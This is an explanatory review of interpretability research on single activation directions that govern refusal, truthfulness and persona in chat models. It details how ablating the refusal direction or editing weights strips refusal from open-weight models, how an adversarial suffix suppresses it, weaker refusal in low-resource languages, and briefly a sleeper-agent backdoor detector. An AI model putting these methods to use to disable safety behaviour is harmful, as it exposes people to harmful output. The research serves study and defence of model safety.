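# Single activation directions that mediate refusal, truthfulness and persona in language models

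## What does it mean to read or switch a behaviour through one direction?

An activation direction is a vector in the space of a language model's internal states, along which some property of the text or the model's behaviour varies. Researchers have found such directions for several high-level behaviours. The best-studied are the refusal of harmful requests, the difference between true and false statements, and character traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For these, researchers can often predict the behaviour by measuring how far an internal state lies along the direction, and can often change it by moving the state along the direction while the model runs. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks.

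If a behaviour depends on a single direction, anyone with the model's weights could find that direction by averaging activations over a few hundred examples, and then monitor, amplify or delete it. But "depends on a single direction" covers several different claims, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

### Activations as points in a space

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The models tested in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) include Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token.

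Each layer makes two additions to a token's list. An attention module brings in information from earlier tokens. Then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, transforms the result. With x for the list as it enters the layer:

x_mid = x + attention(x, earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The running total is the token's residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's total into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of the likely tokens becomes the next piece of the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared channel whose content at any layer is the starting list plus everything earlier components have added. It is a convenient place to intervene because a vector added by a researcher has the same form as a component's output.

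An activation here is the content of the residual stream for one token at one layer. It is a list of numbers that fixes a point in space, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. A list of 4,096 numbers fixes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where lengths and angles work as usual. The projection of an activation x onto a direction u of length 1 is u·x, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and it measures how far x lies along u. One activation has projections onto many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the Matterhorn, whose activation would lie far along directions for tallness, symmetry, "pyramid" and "peak".

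Researchers study directions rather than single neurons because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis, since neurons can end up with mixed meanings for other reasons too. The case for directions is simpler in the residual stream, because nothing in the architecture singles out the individual coordinates there.

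Most of the experiments use chat models, which developers build in two stages. They first train a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, John McCain and soon plant breeders' rights. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and more recently with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The chat model receives each request inside a template, with marker tokens between the user's words and the assistant's reply. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*,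 Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) take their activations at those markers, where the model has processed the whole request but has not yet produced a word.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Reading or switching a behaviour through one direction assumes the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) informally describes this as the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in some space.

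The idea predates chat models, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its prominence to a 2013 finding by Mikolov and colleagues. In the word vectors of an early language model, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", so adding one fixed vector to "king" gives a vector near "queen". In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed what *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) calls the linear subspace hypothesis, which holds that all the information about a concept such as grammatical number lies in a linear subspace, a flat region spanned by one or more directions. The current name, "linear representation hypothesis", caught on after Elhage and colleagues used it in 2022. Lee and colleagues count two new papers with the phrase that year and 447 in 2025.

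The early results already gave reason for caution, since GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the puzzles on one analogy test ("a is to b as c is to what?") but fewer than 30% on a larger one. The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, seems false. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance, and no single direction captures a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak form, that some features are directions, because it allows for features that are not. Lee and colleagues propose limiting each claim to one model, layer, feature and dataset. That seems right, and it means that finding a refusal direction in one model is little evidence for a truth direction in another.

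### Finding, adding and removing a direction

The simplest recipe for a candidate direction is difference-in-means. A researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of examples, A and B, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

r = mean(A) − mean(B)

The researcher can then steer the model by adding a multiple of r to its activations while it runs. The number a sets the strength, and a negative a pushes the other way:

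x' = x + a·r

Directional ablation removes the direction instead. With u for r scaled to length 1, it subtracts exactly as much of u as the activation contains:

x' = x − u(u·x)

In a two-dimensional toy example, class A averages (4, 5) and class B averages (1, 1). The difference is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector is u = (0.6, 0.8). An activation at (5, 5) has a projection onto u of 0.6·5 + 0.8·5 = 7. Ablation subtracts 7u = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6).

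| Activation | Projection onto u | After subtracting r | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5), one example | 7 | (2, 1), projection 2 | (0.8, −0.6), projection 0 |
| (4, 5), mean of A | 6.4 | (1, 1), projection 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12), projection 0 |
| (1, 1), mean of B | 1.4 | (−2, −3), projection −3.6 | (0.16, −0.12), projection 0 |

Subtracting r shifts every activation by the same amount, and it carries the average of A exactly onto the average of B. Ablation does something else. It brings every projection to 0, whereas class B averages 1.4, so it does not simply turn an A into a B. It erases the distinction between the two averages and leaves both at a point that is typical of neither class. Whether the later layers then respond as they would to a B is something only an experiment can settle. (The toy also exaggerates the damage. In two dimensions ablation wipes out half of the space,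 in a real model one dimension out of several thousand.)

Where the operation takes place also matters, so a direction reported without its layer is an incomplete result. Arditi and colleagues add a direction at a single layer but ablate it at every layer and every token, so that no later component can write it back. Raj searched for the best layer to steer and found it roughly 35% to 52% of the way through three of the four models, and 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5.

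Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same direction). Lambert reports −0.843 for the directions of two opposite traits, outgoing and solitary. In high dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random vectors is almost always close to 0. With 4,096 dimensions its typical magnitude is about 0.016, so even 0.2 is far from chance. Cosine similarity is only a rough guide to causal effects, though. In 1,176 tests, Raj steered one behaviour and measured another. The rank correlation between the similarity of the two directions and the effect of one on the other was 0.29.

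Another way to get a direction is to train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the activation's components. The weights form a vector, and *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why this vector can point in a different direction from the difference in means. Suppose that a property varies along one direction and an irrelevant feature varies along another, not quite at right angles to it. Logistic regression, the standard way to train a probe, tilts its weights to cancel the interference from the irrelevant feature. That helps it separate the examples, but the weights no longer point along the property's own direction. The difference in means still points along that direction, provided the irrelevant feature varies independently of the property. In the paper's experiments on true and false statements, the difference in means classified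 about as well as logistic regression and had more effect on the model's answers.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labelled examples at all. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

A penalty during training keeps nearly all of the z values at zero for any given token. Each pair of a value z and its direction d is called a latent, and many latents have a recognisable meaning. A well-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased its value, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge. Rewriting an activation in this way always loses some information, so findings about latents apply to an approximation of the activation.

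### Reading, sufficiency and necessity

Three claims about a direction are easy to confuse, but none implies the others. A property can be *read* from a direction if the projection of activations onto it predicts the property. The direction is *sufficient* for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour where it would not otherwise occur, and *necessary* if removing it stops the behaviour where it would otherwise occur.

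Reading is the easiest to establish. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher value than a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The detector was a difference in means between prompts such as one that asks "Are you doing something dangerous?" and continues with "yes", and the same prompt with "no". These prompts contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, yet the detector identified triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. This is excellent detection, but it is weaker evidence about the particular direction than it looks because, by MacDiarmid and colleagues' explanation, the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions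 would have separated them.

A probe can also succeed on information that the model does not use. Belinkov (2021) makes this the central criticism of the method in *Probing Classifiers*, because a probe shows that activations correlate with a property but not whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions. The information may be left over from an earlier step and unused by later ones. Or the probe may have learned something that merely accompanies the property in its training data. A very flexible probe can even fit noise, so careful studies train a second probe on random labels and report how much more accurate the real one is.

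Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe reads and what drives a model's output. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, took an existing truth probe, and decomposed the activations with an SAE of 16,384 latents. They then ranked the latents by alignment with the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to each one. The top 100 latents in each ranking had only 12 in common. Ablating latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 latents and 27% with 54. Ablating latents that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%, although removing the probe-only latents changed the probe's own score far more. The difference between shared and probe-only latents was smaller on repetition (10.5% against 5.9% across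 five runs), and part of it comes from the design, since the shared latents were selected for their influence on the answer. Still, the probe's weights were a poor guide to which latents drive the output.

Activations can also affect behaviour without being easy to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, swapping certain middle-layer activations between images changes the model's count, even though probes recover little about the count from them. A probe may fail because it has the wrong target. Lee and colleagues cite a model of the board game Othello in which linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached 62% to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%.

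To test whether a direction is sufficient or necessary for a behaviour, a researcher has to intervene on it and compare the result with a control, because adding a large enough vector in any direction will change what a model writes. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) tested random vectors on GPT-2-XL, matching their length to that of its anger-minus-calm vector. At normal strength they made no visible difference to the kind of text the model produced, but at ten times that strength they did. A changed answer after steering is therefore weak evidence about a direction unless random vectors of the same length fail to produce the same change. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measures the effect of five random vectors of matching length and subtracts it from the effect of the real one.

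Raj's controls are the most thorough of these. Across 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while random directions of equal length raised it by about 0.001. Directions computed from the same examples with shuffled labels had almost no effect, and neither did random directions that Raj had scaled until they disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real ones did. This is convincing evidence that these particular directions matter, at least for multiple-choice answers in models of 7 to 8 billion weights. But in free text, steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both made the model hallucinate slightly more. Steering also lowered accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems by about 10 percentage points on average, even at settings Raj had chosen to preserve performance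 on three standard benchmarks.

Barez and colleagues define a sufficient component as one that yields the behaviour when it alone is active. In a steering experiment the rest of the model is also running, so "sufficient" has a looser meaning here than in logic. Claims that a direction is "necessary" also need care. If ablating a direction changes nothing, the model may still use it and hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. If ablation stops the behaviour, the direction matters, but other directions may be just as necessary. Arditi and colleagues describe a single direction in each of 13 chat models as "necessary and sufficient" for refusal.

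## Does one direction decide whether a model refuses?

Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with crime, violence and similar harms, and the models usually decline in stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) looked for the internal state behind these refusals in 13 chat models whose weights anyone can download. The models have between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. In each model, they found a single direction that affects refusal. Removing it largely stopped the refusals, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. Many later studies use the same method.

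### Choosing the vector

For each model, the researchers took 128 harmful instructions from existing safety test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. They computed the difference in means at every layer for each template token after the user's request. In a model with 32 layers and five such tokens, this gives 160 candidate vectors.

They then tested these candidates on 32 more harmful instructions and 32 more harmless ones, and chose the one whose ablation most reduced refusal of harmful instructions. Adding it also had to make the model refuse harmless instructions, and ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on them nearly unchanged. They excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might simply block words such as "Sorry" from the output without affecting any earlier decision.

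So the finding concerns the best of many candidates, and most of the others would probably have done worse. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, later removed a similar direction at one layer after another in three newer models. Removing it in the middle layers cut refusal of harmful requests to nearly zero in Qwen2.5 7B and to below 15% in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Refusal stayed much higher when they removed it at other layers.

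### Removing the direction and adding it

Arditi and colleagues first tested the models on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, that they had not used to choose the direction. They searched the answers for typical refusal phrases and also ran Llama Guard 2, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They needed the second check because a model can avoid these phrases and still write nothing harmful. With the direction ablated, the models refused far less often and produced unsafe answers far more often.

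In the second test, the researchers added the vector while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The models began to refuse these too, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga.

The two tests support each other. If ablation worked only by damaging the model, the output would probably be incoherent and would not count as a harmful answer. Adding a vector that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to produce a well-formed refusal to a request about yoga. The tests are strong evidence that this direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models, in the loose sense that applies to steering experiments.

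Ablation also did little other damage. Arditi and colleagues tested the largest model of each family on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge. Ablation changed their scores by between +0.1 and −1.4 percentage points.

The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. All five of the largest models lost ground on it, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The authors point out that its questions, in categories such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, are close to the kind that models refuse. A chat model may do well on some of them partly because it is reluctant to accept a dubious premise, and ablation weakens that reluctance. This explanation is plausible, but the scores can't confirm it, because the same drop would appear if the direction also carried a little information about truth.

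### How a nonsense suffix prevents refusal

A model that refuses a harmful request will sometimes comply if the user appends an adversarial suffix, a particular string of apparently meaningless text. Arditi and colleagues used the refusal direction to study how one such suffix works in Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their models.

By the end of a harmful prompt, the model's activations normally lie far along the refusal direction. Adding an adversarial suffix reduced their component along this direction to about the level seen for harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it nearly unchanged.

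The researchers traced the drop to attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They examined the heads that contribute most to the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. These heads normally attend to the user's instruction. When the adversarial suffix was added, their attention shifted to it and they contributed less to the refusal direction. On this account, the suffix keeps information about the request from reaching the place where refusal starts, rather than leading the model to classify the request as harmless.

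This explanation shows that the direction is useful for more than switching refusal on and off. But it is based on one suffix in one small model, so it may not hold for suffix attacks in general.

### What the single direction leaves unexplained

Llama 2 fits the single-direction account least well. Its default system prompt, which precedes the conversation, contains lengthy standing instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. The researchers removed the refusal direction from the 7B model by permanently editing its weights, which has the same effect as ablation, and tested it on another set of harmful requests. 79.9% of the requests succeeded without the system prompt, but only 22.6% succeeded with it. The larger Llama 2 models behaved similarly, while Qwen models complied at high rates with or without a system prompt.

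A paragraph of instructions restored refusal after ablation, which should not have been possible if all refusal ran through the one direction. Perhaps ablation removes the model's habit of refusing but leaves intact its ability to follow an explicit order to refuse. Two smaller observations fit this idea. An edited model that no longer declined harmful requests could still write refusal phrases when asked to, and it still answered that it would refuse when asked how it would respond to a harmful request.

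It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say that "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and that it might equally represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing with a simple name. One of their results favours "harm". The direction they took from a chat model also separated harmful from harmless instructions in the corresponding base model, so post-training seems to have used a distinction that was already there.

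Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that the model has separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Activations at the last token of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the last token of the template that follows it grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. At that later token, a harmful request that the model went on to answer sat among the harmless ones. Each position gives its own difference in means, and adding either one to the activations for a harmless request can make the model refuse.

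To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests asking whether the request could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", and they take this to mean that the model's judgment of harm had not changed.

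The first half of this result is convincing. The second is weaker because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so a vector that promotes refusal words would make "No" more likely regardless of the model's judgment. When a reader asked about this, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may act shallowly, by directly eliciting refusal words, and that it is an open question whether models have any deeper concept of declining to answer.

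*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) examined one of the newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Refusal in that model depended on the written reasoning as well as on the direction, so the 2024 result does not carry over unchanged.

### Does the direction work in other languages?

Arditi and colleagues worked with English prompts. If their direction represents refusal in general, rather than something tied to English phrasing, it should also control refusal in German or Thai.

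Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether a refusal direction computed from English prompts also works in other languages. They machine-translated the English prompts into 13 other languages, giving 572 harmful requests per language. Ablating the English direction in models from four families raised compliance substantially in every language. They then repeated the experiment on three models using directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts, and each worked about as well as the English one. Compliance was close to or above 90% in nearly every combination. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel, which explains why one can replace another.

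Yoruba, a West African language, was the exception. Before any intervention, Gemma 2 9B complied with 56.6% of the harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 0.4% in English, and Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% in Yoruba. Adding the English refusal direction reduced Gemma's compliance to zero in most other languages, but only to 28% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues therefore limited their claim to "safety-aligned" languages, those in which the model reliably refuses harmful requests without intervention.

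The sample included only one badly protected language, so it was hard to say what happens outside that group. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and computed a direction from each. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Qwen2.5 14B complied with, by request language and source of the ablated direction.

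| Direction ablated | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

Ablating the English or Belarusian direction makes the model comply more in nearly every language. Ablating the Bashkir direction has almost no effect in English and, contrary to expectation, makes the model comply less in Bashkir itself. The Tajik direction is much weaker than the English one, but ablating it still raises compliance from 4.9% to 33.2% in English and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian. Ivanova's conclusion that directions from the two worst-protected languages fail on every target is therefore too strong for Tajik. The model hardly refused in Tajik even before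 ablation, so the test in that language could not have shown much.

The choice of layer may also have made these directions less effective. Ivanova took them from layer 30, where the Bashkir direction is almost at right angles to the English one. The Bashkir direction is closest to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25. A search of all layers might have found better directions. The experiment also covers only one model and relies on machine translations that Ivanova could check only through related languages.

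A direction found in one model won't necessarily work in another, because there is no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same coordinates. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that a refusal vector from LLaDA 8B, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, had no measurable effect on Llama 3 8B.

### Why models refuse less in some languages

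Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba but only 3.5% in German. If the model has one refusal direction for all languages, this difference needs an explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the activations of harmful and harmless requests lie closer together outside English, so the model has trouble telling them apart. Based on their measurements, poor separation cannot be the main reason for the difference. Their separation score, which has a maximum of 1, falls from 0.50 in English to 0.22 in German, but it is 0.32 in Yoruba, so the two groups are separated more cleanly in Yoruba than in German.

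Aziz and colleagues propose instead that the model detects the harm but does not act on it. They extended the test to 23 languages and ranked them by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Averaged over three models, refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in the ten best-represented languages to 43.9% in the six least-represented. Refusal of harmless requests averaged only 9.8% in those six, so the models were not refusing at random.

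They then computed one direction from the ten well-represented languages and measured how well it separated harmful from harmless requests in the others. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, including several in which the model seldom refused. But harmful requests in the low-resource languages projected less far along the direction, so fewer reached the range in which the model refuses. Adding the direction restored much of the missing refusal, though it had to be added more strongly in these languages, and the model still didn't refuse some requests.

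The AUROC figures may make the models look somewhat better than they are. The harmless prompts in this dataset are everyday tasks, which differ from the harmful ones in topic and style as well as in harm, and a direction can pick up on those differences. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, avoided this problem by pairing each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of the same structure and length. They translated the pairs into 17 other languages and sorted all 18 languages, including English, into four tiers by the amount of training data available.

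Even with matched pairs, probes could detect harm in the top three tiers, with an AUROC of at least 0.85. They did worse in the fourth tier, and for Yoruba and Zulu they were close to chance in the late layers. So both explanations seem to be right, for different languages. In Hindi or Turkish, the model has the information, but too little of it lies along the refusal direction. In the languages with the least data, the information itself is weak.

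Refusal fell quite sharply between the second tier of languages, which includes Arabic and Korean, and the third, which includes Turkish and Hindi. Ifebi and colleagues presented the prompts in four forms per language and measured the share of language-form combinations in which a model mostly refused. That share fell from 75% in the second tier to 31% in the third for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 88% to 50% for Qwen2.5 7B. They infer that refusal works like a threshold, and that the direction stays intact in low-resource languages but receives too weak a signal. However, they only measured activations, so the causal evidence for this account comes mainly from steering experiments by Aziz and colleagues.

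If the direction is intact, a developer could strengthen the signal without retraining the model. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tried this in Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba using only English activations. The intervention restored refusal in four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters while lowering MMLU scores by less than 0.35 points, though in some conditions it had little effect or backfired.

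Adding the direction for every request would make a model refuse harmless requests too, so Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide for each request whether to add the direction or ablate it. They calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language. In the six least-represented languages, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 percentage points without intervention to 54.5 with the classifier. An earlier steering method given the same examples reached 33.6, no better than no intervention.

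The classifier worked better with ten directions than with one. Later work on English prompts has also found whole regions of directions that control refusal, but most of these extra directions may be specific to certain languages. Ifebi and colleagues fitted five refusal directions in each of three models. On average across the non-English languages, only the first direction in each model still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and some of the other four ranked harmless requests above harmful ones.

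## Is refusal one direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues kept only the best of their candidate vectors, so their search could only return a single direction and can't show that no other would have worked. Later researchers looked for others and found many. Researchers now disagree about whether these extra directions are separate mechanisms for refusing or different ways of influencing the same one.

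### Searching for directions by gradient descent

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent, the step-by-step method that also trains neural networks, instead of averaging activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until it had two properties. The first is monotonic scaling, which means that adding more of the vector to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. The second is surgical ablation, which means that removing the vector makes the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse but leaves its responses to harmless requests unchanged.

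In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating the optimised vector suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference in means, with fewer side effects. Ablating the difference in means lowered seven models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, by an average of 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the optimised vector. So part of the drop that Arditi and colleagues saw on this test probably came from a part of their vector that isn't needed for refusal. The remaining drop appeared in all seven models, which fits their explanation that ablation weakens a useful reluctance.

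The next step was to look for whole regions of such vectors. Take several directions b₁, b₂ and so on, all at right angles to one another, and form every mixture of them that uses no negative amounts:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

If every such mixture has both refusal properties, the region is a concept cone. A two-dimensional cone is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows, and a three-dimensional one is like the space inside the corner of a room. The cone excludes negative amounts because moving backwards along one of the arrows makes refusal less likely.

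Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. To check a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and ablated each one. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, and this happened sooner in small models. In Gemma 2 2B the decline was marked beyond four dimensions. The figure of five therefore depends on how many weak directions one accepts, so it isn't a count of refusal mechanisms. It may also depend on how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, which is 5,120 in Qwen2.5 14B but only 1,536 in the 1.5B version.

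### Directions at right angles can still interact

The directions that span a cone don't necessarily have independent effects, even though they are perpendicular. Within one layer, removing a direction u leaves the projection onto a perpendicular direction v unchanged. But the next layer computes its output from the whole activation. Suppose that its MLP adds to v whatever part of the projection onto u exceeds 2. An activation with projections of 5 on u and 1 on v then leaves the layer with 1 + 3 = 4 on v. If a researcher ablates u first, the MLP adds nothing, and the projection onto v stays at 1 instead of rising to 4.

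Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test than perpendicularity, called representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

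They then searched for refusal directions that were independent of the difference in means and of every direction they had already found. They found several, and each suppressed refusal more than random vectors did, though later ones had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating these directions together worked better with each one added, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the single difference in means. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

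Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. The additive effect is their best evidence, because four copies of the same direction would not have added up. However, it took four independent directions to outperform the single difference-in-means direction, which counts in favour of the latter. The search may also have been too narrow to find truly different mechanisms, because all of the directions were trained towards the same target responses, which the researchers had generated with the difference-in-means direction.

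The model might also never use an optimised vector in ordinary operation. To check, the researchers looked for text suffixes that lower the activation along the first independent direction. They found some, so a prompt's wording can evidently affect this direction. With these suffixes the model complied with 36% of harmful requests, about as many as when they ablated the direction itself. But they had also trained the suffixes to elicit compliance by any route, so the 36% can't all be attributed to this direction.

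### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models decline more than harmful requests. They may also decline to watch a video they can't see or to answer a question that leaves out necessary details. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six categories concern safety, content policy or professional advice, two concern missing abilities, and two concern unclear questions. The last is over-refusal, in which the model declines a harmless request because it looks harmful.

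In Gemma, cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly orthogonal. Safety and policy refusals formed one cluster, and refusals due to missing abilities or information formed another.

These similarities are hard to interpret because all of the vectors except the over-refusal direction are computed by subtracting the same harmless average. Suppose the averages for two categories are as far from each other as each is from the harmless one. The three points then form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.5, even if refusal has nothing to do with it. A value of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of a shared refusal component, and interventions are a better test.

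Joad and colleagues steered each model along each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the model refused exactly half of each group without steering. All the directions gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, which they describe as a single control knob. In Gemma, steering raised refusal of harmful prompts to between 92% and 100%, and of harmless prompts to between 93% and 100%.

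Any two directions would look alike when a model refuses nearly everything, so the less extreme cases are more informative. They show the same pattern. Steering with Llama's direction for incomplete requests produced refusal rates of 65% on harmful prompts and 70% on harmless ones, and Qwen's produced 50% and 47%. No direction noticeably improved any model's ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, partly because steering adds the same vector to every activation whatever the request.

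A classifier that labels responses only as "refused" or "complied" makes steering look simpler than it is, because it misses how the wording of a refusal changes with the direction used. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it is not human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality.

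Ablation separated the categories more clearly. With the safety direction removed, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the four categories about abilities and unclear questions. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories was much more effective, ending 87% of refusals in Qwen, 81% in Gemma and 70% in Llama on a pool of prompts from every category.

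The success of the mixture is good evidence that the category directions share a component, because averaging keeps what they have in common and dilutes the rest. If every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.5, the average of all 11 would have a similarity of 0.74 with each of them. However, on the same pool, the main safety direction ended only 2% of refusals in Gemma, 13% in Qwen and 14% in Llama, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse of safety refusals. The size of the difference between single-category and mixed directions is therefore uncertain.

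Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine what the directions contain. For each category in Gemma and Llama, they selected the ten latents whose activity best distinguished refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. A small core of latents recurred across categories, including those for harmful requests and prohibited content. Many more appeared in only one or a few categories, such as those for harassment or for requests involving unsupported media. Combinations of refusal latents closely reproduced the original directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.85 and 0.97. On this account, the 11 directions are different mixtures of an overlapping set of latents, and the shared latents produce most of the effect of steering.

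That reading seems reasonable, with two reservations. Another language model wrote the descriptions of the latents, and it described some shared latents as harm-related in one dataset and capability-related in another. Steering with latents was also less uniform than steering with averages. When steered with the combination for crime-related requests, Llama refused 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of harmful ones.

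A second direction would be most useful for over-refusal, since a developer could remove mistaken refusals and keep justified ones. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied over-refusal in Llama 3.1 8B with tasks such as translating or classifying text that contains alarming words. The average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests. The over-refusal direction also varied by task. Ablating the harmful-request direction reduced justified refusals more than mistaken ones.

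Maskey and colleagues also report that over-refusal occupies more dimensions, because it takes more components to account for 80% of the variation among the activations. This does not show that controlling over-refusal takes more dimensions. The mistaken refusals came from several tasks, and the researchers found that activations in the middle layers are organised mainly by task. A varied set of prompts will spread over many dimensions even if the decision to refuse depends on one.

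### Recognising harm and declining to help

The 11 categories differ in why a model declines, whereas Zhao, Huang and colleagues distinguished a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. The two directions are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of around 0.1 in Llama 2. The researchers took them from different tokens after noticing that a model refuses far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing. Much of the refusal seems to form at those template tokens, after the model has processed the request.

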